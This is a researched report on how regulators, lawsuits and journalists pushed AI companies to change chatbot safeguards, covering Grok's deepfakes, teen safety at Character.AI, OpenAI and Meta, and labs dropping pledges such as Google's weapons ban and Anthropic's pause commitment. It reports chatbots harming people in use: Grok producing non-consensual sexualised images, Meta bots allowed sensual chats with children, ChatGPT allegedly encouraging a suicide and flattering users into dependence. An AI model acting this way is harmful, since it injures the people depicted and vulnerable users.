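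Other governments acted at about the same time. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Bonta opened an investigation in California on 14 January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days later. The European Commission began proceedings against X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

X and xAI restricted Grok's image features in two stages. On 9 January, they allowed only paying subscribers to request images from Grok's account on X. The British government objected that this turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. Free users could still make such images elsewhere, including in Grok's own app. On 14 January, X said it had stopped the account from editing photos of real people into revealing clothes for all users, including subscribers. It also said it would block users from generating such pictures of real people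 in countries where they were illegal, and that xAI would do the same in the Grok app.

CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* reports that Ofcom called the new measures a "welcome development" but continued its investigation. Later tests supported that decision. Reuters journalists uploaded clothed photos of themselves and their colleagues to the private Grok chatbot and asked for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not consented. The chatbot complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month, although Grok's public account on X was producing far fewer such images than before.

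Regulators contributed to the restrictions. The first restriction came on the day of Ofcom's deadline and the second came two days after Ofcom opened its investigation. X limited part of the second to places where the images were illegal. But X was also facing bans abroad and public outrage, so it is impossible to say how much any one authority achieved. The journalists and researchers who documented the images gave all of these authorities evidence to act on.

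Ofcom's legal process is slower than the Garante's was against ChatGPT, because Ofcom must gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and let the company reply before it can impose a penalty. By February 2026, it had issued no provisional or final notice against X or xAI over the images, according to Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request*. Ofcom also said that month that the Online Safety Act did not allow it to investigate how the standalone Grok service created illegal images, because of the way the law treats chatbots. The UK Information Commissioner's Office opened its own investigation into Grok under data-protection law, which covers xAI as well as X.

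## Chatbots and teenagers: reporting, lawsuits and new safeguards

Since 2024, parents have sued Character.AI and OpenAI over the deaths of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. In 2025, Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules let its chatbots have "sensual" conversations with children. All three companies then restricted what teenagers could do with their chatbots. Character.AI went furthest, ending open-ended chat for under-18s. OpenAI added parental controls and a system that estimates users' ages, but in 2026 testers found serious failures in both. None of these lawsuits is known to have led to a finding that a chatbot caused a death.

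| Date | Safeguard | What came shortly before | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI adds crisis messages and filters for minors | Garcia lawsuit | Announced alongside condolences to the family |
| August 2025 | Meta deletes rules allowing romantic chat with children | Questions from Reuters | The rules were a mistake |
| September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls | Raine lawsuit | Credited advocacy groups and two attorneys general |
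| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s | Lawsuits, a federal inquiry and new legislation | News reports and regulators' questions |
| January 2026 | OpenAI launches age prediction | More lawsuits; plans to allow adult content | Protecting teenagers while giving adults more freedom |
| January 2026 | Meta pauses teenagers' access to AI characters | A trial due the following week | An updated version was not ready |
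| August 2026 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens | Lawsuits continuing in California | Built on its earlier protections |

### Character.AI

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters, many created by other users. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company in a Florida federal court over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had been struggling with his mental health, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). She also sued Google, which had rehired Character.AI's founders.

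That week, the company announced stricter filters for minors, a reminder after an hour of chatting, and a pop-up directing users who mentioned self-harm to a crisis line. In December, days after two Texas families sued, it introduced a separate version for teenagers.

Character.AI's new version still exposed teenagers to a great deal of harmful material. In September 2025, the campaign groups ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative published a test in which adults spent 50 hours talking to its characters through accounts registered to children. The groups counted 669 harmful interactions, about one every five minutes. Sexual exploitation was the most common kind. The groups were looking for faults and had no earlier results for comparison, so the safeguards may still have reduced the problem.

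Character.AI had argued in court that the US Constitution protected its chatbots' output as free speech. In May 2025, the judge in Garcia's case declined to accept that argument at such an early stage and let most of the claims proceed. The company then faced the prospect of handing over internal records and defending itself before a jury.

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it would limit them to two hours a day at first, then reduce the limit to zero. The company said it was responding to news reports and questions from regulators. It did not cite the lawsuits, though they may have played a part.

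Character.AI lost a fairly small part of its audience through the ban, since minors made up less than a tenth of users by stated age. To find minors who lied about their age, the company introduced a model that considers which characters a person chooses, along with other data, according to TechYes' *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*. Child-safety advocates welcomed the ban, but Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported doubts about the age checks.

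Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that some teenagers might harm themselves when they lost access to the chatbots, and asked the state to issue a public warning. Character.AI told KQED that it had consulted experts on teenagers' online safety and given users lists of other forums and mental health resources (KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*).

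In January 2026, Garcia settled with Character.AI, its founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, on terms that were not immediately public, ABC 17 News reported. The ban came more than two months before the settlement was announced, so the final agreement cannot have caused it, but the wish to limit further claims may have. Because of the settlement, no jury would decide whether the company was responsible for Setzer's death.

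### OpenAI's parental controls

On 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had isolated him from his family and become his "suicide coach" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). In November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death, saying that it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported having had suicidal thoughts years before he started using it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025).

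On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations and said it would introduce parental controls. A week later, it promised to introduce them within a month. eWeek's *OpenAI Will Add Parental Controls to ChatGPT This Month* noted that the company had already been working on safeguards. OpenAI released the controls on 29 September, 34 days after the lawsuit was filed.

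To use the controls, a parent invites a teenager to link their ChatGPT accounts, and the teenager must accept. Linking turns on filters for graphic content, sexual or violent role play, dangerous viral challenges and extreme beauty ideals. The parent can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off voice conversations, image generation or memory of earlier chats, but cannot read the teenager's conversations.

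OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) explains how alerts to parents are meant to work. Software looks for signs that a teenager may be considering self-harm, and a small team of trained people reviews what it finds. If they see acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification. A teenager can unlink the account, but OpenAI will tell the parent.

OpenAI thanked Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns for children's safety online, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware for informing its approach. The attorneys general were then reviewing the company's restructuring and had written to it about deaths linked to chatbots. OpenAI did not mention the Raines, but their lawsuit probably determined when the controls appeared, since the company announced them the day the family sued and launched them within five weeks. Common Sense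 Media and the attorneys general may have had more influence on what the controls included.

### How OpenAI estimates a user's age

Parental controls help only families who set them up. In January 2026, OpenAI began using a model to estimate which other accounts belonged to minors. The estimate is based on how long an account has existed, when and how the person uses it, and the age they have given. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists general topics of conversation. If the model estimates that someone may be under 18, ChatGPT applies teenage settings automatically. An adult who gets these settings by mistake can remove them by sending a selfie or identity document to Persona, an outside verification company.

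OpenAI promised to use the safer settings when it was unsure of a user's age, but did not publish accuracy figures in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). Suppose 100 of every 1,000 accounts belong to teenagers, and the system finds 80 of them but also flags 5 percent of the adults. It would restrict 45 adults along with the 80 teenagers, and leave 20 teenagers with adult settings. OpenAI could find more of those 20 by lowering the threshold for flagging accounts, but it would then have to ask more adults for proof of age.

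OpenAI had a reason to check users' ages besides protecting teenagers. It was preparing to allow adult content, according to Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026), and needed a way to keep minors from seeing it. The company might therefore have built an age check eventually even without the lawsuits.

In August 2026, OpenAI combined its protections into ChatGPT for Teens, a group of settings it turns on for users it knows or thinks are 13 to 17. It added parental alerts about eating disorders and let parents choose hours when new chats start in ChatGPT's existing study mode, which gives hints instead of answers. Under OpenAI's rules, the underlying model should not claim to have feelings or encourage emotional dependence.

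### Testing ChatGPT for Teens

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, had tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August. After the launch, it repeated the same prompts on similar accounts, sending more than 4,000 in all. In October, it rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s and asked OpenAI to keep them off the service until it was safe (*ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*).

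Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role play and encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult more often than before. But it became less likely to direct them to professional help. For prompts that clinicians had identified as calling for a crisis resource, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33 percent of its answers before the launch and 23 percent afterwards. Referrals to a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68 to 58 percent, as Fowler (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe*.

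If the clinicians had picked out 100 prompts, a fall from 33 hotline mentions to 23 could plausibly be chance. With 500 prompts, the same percentage-point drop would be very unlikely to be chance. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model during those weeks, so the new settings may not have caused the decline. Either way, the launch did not produce the improvement that OpenAI had advertised.

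No parent received an alert when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, some for as long as an hour. Four alerts arrived during the wider tests, all for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI later disclosed that alerts could take several hours to start working on a newly linked account, but the testers also saw failures well after that. A parent who linked accounts because of a sudden crisis might therefore receive no alert.

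Age prediction failed too. Over a week, testers used accounts registered to adults to send about 1,000 prompts, mentioning things like puberty and middle-school homework. None of the accounts switched to teenage settings, even after testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. A week may have been too short for a system that looks for patterns over time, but OpenAI had promised to use the safer settings when in doubt.

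The institute receives money from philanthropists and technology companies, including some whose products it tests, and says it has full control over its results. Its parent organisation advised OpenAI on the 2025 controls, and one of the parent's senior directors called them "a good starting point", so the institute's harsh verdict a year later is harder to dismiss as coming from a group that had always opposed the company.

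No comparable before-and-after test is known for Character.AI's ban or Meta's restrictions.

### Meta's internal rules

On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's rules permitted its chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" (reprinted in Dawn, *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*, 2025). The rules, in a leaked document of more than 200 pages, set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the chatbots (Willison, *15th August 2025*, 2025).

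Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. A spokesperson called them erroneous and inconsistent with company policy, but Reuters reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document. Meta would not release the revised rules, so outsiders could not check what had replaced the deleted passages.

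The next day, Senator Josh Hawley ordered Meta to preserve its records and hand over documents. He complained that the company had made retractions "only after this alarming content came to light" (Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*). Senator Edward Markey also wrote to Meta, citing a warning he had sent the company in 2023. On 25 August, 44 attorneys general warned Meta and other AI companies that they would hold the companies responsible for harming children.

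Four days later, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or romance with teenagers, and was limiting which AI characters they could use. In January 2026, it paused all access to the characters for teenagers and for people whose stated age it doubted. Teenagers could still use Meta's general AI assistant. Fine Day Radio reported that the company announced the pause a week before it was due to stand trial in Los Angeles over its apps' alleged harm to children.

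Meta then began giving parents more information. In July 2026, it said it would alert them if their teenager's conversations with its AI suggested a risk of suicide (ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026)). In October, it let parents see the topics their children had discussed in the Meta AI app, but not the conversations themselves, according to Hutchinson's *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026).

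Reuters deserves nearly all the credit for the deletion of the passages, because Meta removed them in response to Reuters' questions, before any senator had written. The cause of the pause five months later is less clear. The letters and the reporting had made AI characters a political problem for Meta, and the trial gave it a reason to act that month.

### What the lawsuits added

Journalists revealed a written policy that parents could not have discovered from a child's phone, and the lawsuits produced other evidence. The Raines quoted their son's conversations at length in their complaint, and OpenAI gave its own account of them in its reply. In a separate case against Meta, New Mexico's attorney general obtained internal messages and published some of them in January 2026. The state alleged that the messages showed Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, approving minors' access to AI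 companions despite warnings from safety staff. Meta accused the state of selecting documents to give a misleading picture.

The lawsuits also made it more expensive to leave a product unchanged. In January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', be coordinated so the courts could handle shared evidence and legal questions together (Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026)). By December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

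Meta's largest settlement concerned social media. In August 2026, Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay 52 attorneys general up to $17.1 billion, about $5 billion of which depends on its rivals accepting similar rules. The terms listed in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) do not mention chatbots, but they require Meta to tell children, teenagers and adults apart with a set level of accuracy within a year. An independent auditor will check its compliance. The age checks could also improve Meta's restrictions on AI characters, if it uses them there too.

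### The federal inquiry and California's law

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they tested and monitored their chatbots' effects on children. The Commission issued the orders under its power to study an industry, so the companies had to provide information but did not have to change any product. When Character.AI announced its ban, it mentioned questions from regulators, which may have included this order.

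California's governor signed the state's companion-chatbot act, SB 243, on 13 October 2025. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Since January 2026, their operators have had to:

- tell users that they are talking to AI, if a reasonable person might think otherwise
- maintain and publish a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts
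- remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours
- take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for those minors

People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, operators must also report each year on how often they refer users to crisis services.

SB 243 cannot fully explain the largest restrictions, because it does not require companies to bar teenagers. Stricter proposals may have had more influence. On the day he signed SB 243, the governor vetoed a bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children. On 28 October, Hawley and other senators introduced a federal bill to ban AI companions for minors. Character.AI announced its own ban the next day. The company must have prepared its decision before the bill was introduced, but it would already have known about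 the pressure for limits. Garcia and Matthew Raine had testified before Hawley's Senate subcommittee in September, and politicians of both parties were calling for restrictions.

State officials are now challenging what OpenAI says about its safeguards. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states filed coordinated lawsuits on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states mainly allege that the company made unfounded safety claims, including to parents. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent and of making people dependent through flattering answers, which GPT-4o's users had complained about in 2025. The courts have not yet ruled on these claims. If the states win, a company that advertises parental alerts or age checks could be liable when they do not work as described, and results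 like the Youth AI Safety Institute's would become evidence against it.

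## How labs resist criticism and withdraw what they conceded

AI labs sometimes fight their critics and sometimes take back promises. After a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, Google dismissed one of its AI ethics researchers, and a second says it dismissed her too. OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. Other companies' responses were milder. Amazon argued with its auditors in public, and another company sent whistleblowing campaigners a cease-and-desist letter. Google promised not to build AI for weapons after a staff revolt in 2018, but dropped the promise in February 2025. A year later, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind.

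### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

A large language model learns from huge amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked whether developers should keep making these models bigger. Google's BERT had 340 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and its Switch-C, announced in 2021, had 1.57 trillion.

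Bigger models use more energy. The researchers cited an estimate that training one model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about five tonnes a year. They added that the people most exposed to climate change were among the least likely to benefit from the models.

Bigger models also need more text than anyone can check. OpenAI built GPT-2's training set from pages linked on Reddit, where 67 percent of American users were men. Some developers discarded any page containing any of about 400 words, most of them sexual, which would also have removed writing by LGBTQ people. Once a dataset is too large to document, nobody can trace where a model's prejudices came from.

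The researchers also argued that language models do not understand what they write. They called such a model a "stochastic parrot" because it combines words by probability, without reference to meaning. Readers tend to assume that fluent text has a thinking author, so they may trust it too much. Israeli police once arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his Facebook greeting, "good morning", as "attack them". Later models became far more capable than the word "parrot" suggests, but fluent mistakes can mislead people whether or not a model understands anything.

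### How Gebru and Mitchell left Google

Timnit Gebru, co-author of the Gender Shades audit, led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. Both worked on the paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" with other Google staff and outside researchers, including Emily Bender of the University of Washington. In November 2020, a senior manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper.

Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* contains both sides' emails to staff. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, wrote that reviewers had received the paper a day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks. He also said it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy teams about the paper before writing it, and had waited two months for their comments. Both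 accounts of the timing could be true, since telling a team about a planned paper is different from submitting it for review.

Missing references are normally a reason to revise a paper. Gebru said she asked what she could change and sent a detailed reply, but received only another order to withdraw the paper. Dean later complained that one figure, probably the 284-tonne estimate, was "off by close to a factor of a hundred". Gebru replied that many of Google's peers had cited the same source.

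The two sides also disagree about how she left. Gebru set conditions for staying, including that Google name the people who had reviewed the paper. Dean said she had promised to leave if Google refused, and that the company accepted her resignation. Gebru said she had never offered to resign, according to VentureBeat, but Data Center Dynamics reported that she had told Google she would resign after an appropriate time if it would not discuss the paper further. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that she asked to settle a last date after her holiday, but Google cut off her email before she returned. It seems she made a conditional offer to leave later, and Google ended her employment immediately. Nearly 2,700 employees signed a letter supporting her.

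Google dismissed Mitchell on 19 February 2021, after locking her out of its systems for five weeks, according to BNN Bloomberg. The company accused her of taking confidential documents and other employees' private data, The National reported. Mitchell said she had acted to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal. Copying such files could be a serious breach of security rules whatever the motive, so her dismissal is weaker evidence of retaliation than Gebru's.

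The paper still appeared at a conference that March, listing "Shmargaret Shmitchell" as an author. Mitchell said Google had ordered her to remove her real name.

### What Google changed, and what it did not

The dispute drew attention to how Google edited other research. Since June 2020, the company had required extra review of papers on "sensitive topics", including China, the oil industry and bias in its own services, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). The draft of one paper, on software that recommends content, warned of disinformation and political polarisation. A manager gave instructions to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The published version said that such systems could promote accurate information and fairness.

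Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, told colleagues that company lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks" in a paper about models leaking their training data. The lawyers also removed the word "breach". Google said it was correcting inaccurate uses of legal terms, which might explain that removal, but "concerns" is not a legal term.

On the day Google dismissed Mitchell, Dean apologised to staff for his handling of Gebru's departure. BusinessLive's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021) describes a staff meeting that day at which managers promised clearer rules and a questionnaire to identify risky projects early. In its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021), Google reported that it had made research review more consistent and transparent, assigned specialists to review some sensitive departures, and more than doubled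 the team that tries to retain staff.

Google wrote that it made these changes after "a prominent researcher left", so Gebru and the employees who protested deserve much of the credit. But Google still reviewed sensitive papers, and outsiders could not tell whether it altered fewer of them than before.

The paper's own requests had mixed results.

| What Bender and colleagues asked for | What happened |
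|---|---|
| Weigh and report energy costs | Partly met: some companies disclosed emissions or energy use, but AI21 Labs later stopped |
| Collect only as much training data as developers can document | Not met, although EU law now requires a public summary |
| Describe a model's uses and tests | Largely met for major models, through model cards and system cards |
| Imagine how a project could fail before building it | Partly met: Google required a full ethics review, but only before launching a language model |
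| Explore watermarks that identify AI-written text | Partly met: the Future of Life Institute praised Google DeepMind's watermarking in 2026 |
| Pursue research that does not depend on ever larger models | Mostly not met: leading labs kept building larger models |

Little of this can be credited to the paper alone. Google staff had proposed model cards two years earlier, and the EU's rules had many other supporters. The paper's most expensive request, that labs stop relying on size, had the least effect.

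### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025, Elon Musk was suing OpenAI to stop its restructuring. The lawsuit allowed OpenAI to issue subpoenas, legal demands for documents, to people and groups outside the case. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, reported that at least seven critical nonprofits had received them:

- the Midas Project
- Encode
- the Future of Life Institute
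- the San Francisco Foundation
- the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity
- Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology
- Ekō

OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding the groups. In many of the subpoenas, it also demanded the names of all their other funders and every document they had about OpenAI's structure. The Midas Project's files included confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees. OpenAI asked Encode for its communications about California's SB 53, which Encode had worked on, and reportedly asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology about two other state bills.

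Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had filed a brief in Musk's case opposing the restructuring. He added that the other groups also seemed to oppose it and that Musk might have been backing them. According to The Decoder, Kwon denied trying to intimidate anyone and said that OpenAI had only commented on SB 53, not opposed it.

OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask whether Musk, its opponent in court, was paying for briefs against it. But Encode's lobbying on SB 53 had little to do with that question. The Midas Project was an unlikely front for Musk, since it had one employee, Tyler Johnston, and had publicly reported less than $75,000 in income the previous year. The San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, said OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay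 the nonprofits' legal fees.

OpenAI seems to have obtained much less than it asked for, at least from the Midas Project. Lawyers told Johnston he did not have to produce everything, and by October he had not done so. In August, after seeing how widely OpenAI was searching, a judge said the court was reconsidering its decision to let the company seek evidence about Musk's attempt to buy it. According to *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025), a magistrate judge then blocked further requests for evidence about Musk's $97.4 billion offer and any part Meta had played in it. The Future of Life Institute still received another subpoena on 2 October.

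The demands burdened even groups that handed over little. Several insurers refused to cover the Midas Project, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Encode's lawyers worked for free, which saved the three-person group thousands of dollars or more. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, waited until SB 53 had become law to speak publicly about his subpoena. He did not want to distract from the bill, he explained in an account quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*.

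The subpoenas also brought OpenAI more criticism, including from inside the company. Joshua Achiam, who led its mission alignment team, wrote that "this doesn't seem great", and that saying so might put his career at risk. Charities kept campaigning over OpenAI's assets, and the Future of Life Institute kept grading the company's safety practices. The subpoenas may have discouraged other small groups from speaking up, but this would be almost impossible to detect.

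### Google's promise not to build weapons

In March 2018, the press revealed that Google was helping with Project Maven, the US military's drone-video project. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. In May, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics opposed to autonomous weapons, published an open letter supporting the employees. The group asked Google to leave the project and promise not to develop military technology.

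On 1 June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract. A week later, it published AI principles that listed uses it would not pursue. The employees probably deserve most of the credit, because their protest came first and Google could not easily replace them. The academics supported demands that Google already faced.

Google promised less than the academics wanted. It ruled out technology whose "principal purpose" was to injure people, but said it would continue other work with the military, such as cybersecurity and training. Google could have argued that even Project Maven complied, because software that labels objects in a video does not itself injure anyone.

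The principles did affect Google's business. In October 2018, the company dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because, it said, it could not be sure the work would fit them. According to Google, its reviewers also decided against selling a general-purpose face-recognition service and halted development of custom AI tools for judging creditworthiness.

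Google removed the list of prohibited uses on 4 February 2025.

| Subject | Principles from 2018 | Principles from February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall harm | No technology likely to cause overall harm; where the risk is material, only if benefits substantially outweigh it | Go ahead where likely benefits substantially outweigh foreseeable risks |
| Weapons | No weapons, or other technology mainly meant to injure people | No specific rule |
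| Surveillance | None that violates internationally accepted norms | No specific rule |
| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose violates widely accepted principles | Use oversight and checks to align work with those principles |

In a blog post that day, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, described a global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to protect people and support national security. Those are reasons for working with the military in general, but they do not explain why Google had to drop a ban that already allowed most such work, unless it wanted the option of building weapons or was tired of arguing about what the ban covered.

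Other labs were moving the same way. OpenAI had removed its general ban on military use in January 2024. In July 2025, the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the Future of Life Institute counted it among the companies that had once banned military applications and now sought defence work.

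### Pledges to pause at danger thresholds

In its summer 2026 safety index, the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds. Its expert reviewers accused them of "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Axios also noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns, so the finding is worth checking against the companies' own policies.

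In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic wrote that its safety levels "implicitly" required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, as quoted by PC Gamer. In October 2024, the company reaffirmed that it would not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic had already made smaller changes, listed in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In 2024, it extended the time allowed between full tests of a model from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had left too little time to improve the tests. In May 2025, the month it first used its third level of safeguards, it decided that this level need not protect models against theft by sophisticated insiders.

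Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic separated the precautions it would take regardless of what other companies did from stricter ones it recommended to the whole industry. It said it "cannot commit to following" the stricter ones "unilaterally". It now promises to delay a model only in certain situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
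| It has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

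Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, still contains a set of commitments related to competitors. It defines a "highly capable" model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Suppose that Anthropic and two rivals are all about to build such a model, and that all but one of the rivals have strong safeguards. Anthropic would not have to delay, because that promise applies only if it has a clear lead. It also would not have to wait until it matches the rival with strong safeguards, because that promise applies only if every competitor has them. One company without strong safeguards is therefore enough to release Anthropic from both promises.

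OpenAI and Google DeepMind had added similar conditions a year earlier. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but promised to announce any change. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its safety measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The case against Meta is weaker, because the Future of Life Institute does not identify in its summary which wording Meta changed, and its recommendations to Meta do not mention pausing.

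### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic argues that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. It says that if one lab paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. The lab that paused would fall behind and find it harder to do useful safety research or influence policy. An Anthropic executive told *TIME*, as quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

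Anthropic gives other reasons too. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but slower laboratory trials did not clearly show that it was high. Governments had done less than it hoped. The most advanced models might need protection against theft that no single company could provide. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest level of security was "currently not possible".

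The argument about competitors is reasonable if a lab would lose its lead by pausing and its rivals are less careful. But every leading lab can say the same about the others. If they all accept the argument, none will pause, even if each would prefer a general pause to a race. Anthropic recognises this as a collective action problem and wants governments or independent bodies to set rules for everyone. Its uncertainty about biological risk is a weaker reason for dropping the pledge. An unclear threshold makes it harder to persuade other companies to stop, but it could also be a reason for Anthropic to stop sooner.

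thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no lab's safety commitments could be trusted. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risk it could not keep below its own limit. Anthropic can now go ahead with a high-risk model partly on the grounds that competitors' models are already dangerous. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, Anthropic's board and the trust that helps oversee the company must approve the risk report.

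In return, Anthropic promised to disclose more. It must publish a risk report every three to six months and, in some circumstances, submit it to outside reviewers. METR's critical review of October 2026 was about one of these reports. Outsiders can therefore learn more about how dangerous Anthropic considers its models, but the company is less obliged to act on the danger.

### Why the promises did not last

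No outsider could make Google or Anthropic keep these promises. Google's managers could delete the weapons ban from a web page. Anthropic's board can change its policy after consulting the company's trust, as long as it publishes the new version. But OpenAI cannot end its 2025 agreement with California's attorney general on its own.

The promises also became more expensive to keep. Project Maven was a small contract for Google in 2018, but by 2025 military AI was a growing market. When Anthropic first promised to pause, its models were simple chatbots, far from the thresholds that would have required it to stop. By 2026, some of its models had clearly approached those thresholds, and a pause could have meant losing customers to OpenAI or Google. Neither promise bound competitors, who could take whatever business each company turned down.

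Whether a lab keeps a concession may depend most on how much it stands to lose by keeping it. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft are not known to have reversed their 2020 limits on selling face recognition to police, even though nobody outside the companies enforced the limits and rivals were not bound by them. This is probably because the three companies had less to lose.

SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but a developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change. Anthropic covers its legal duties in a separate document, so the law does not necessarily make every promise in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy enforceable.
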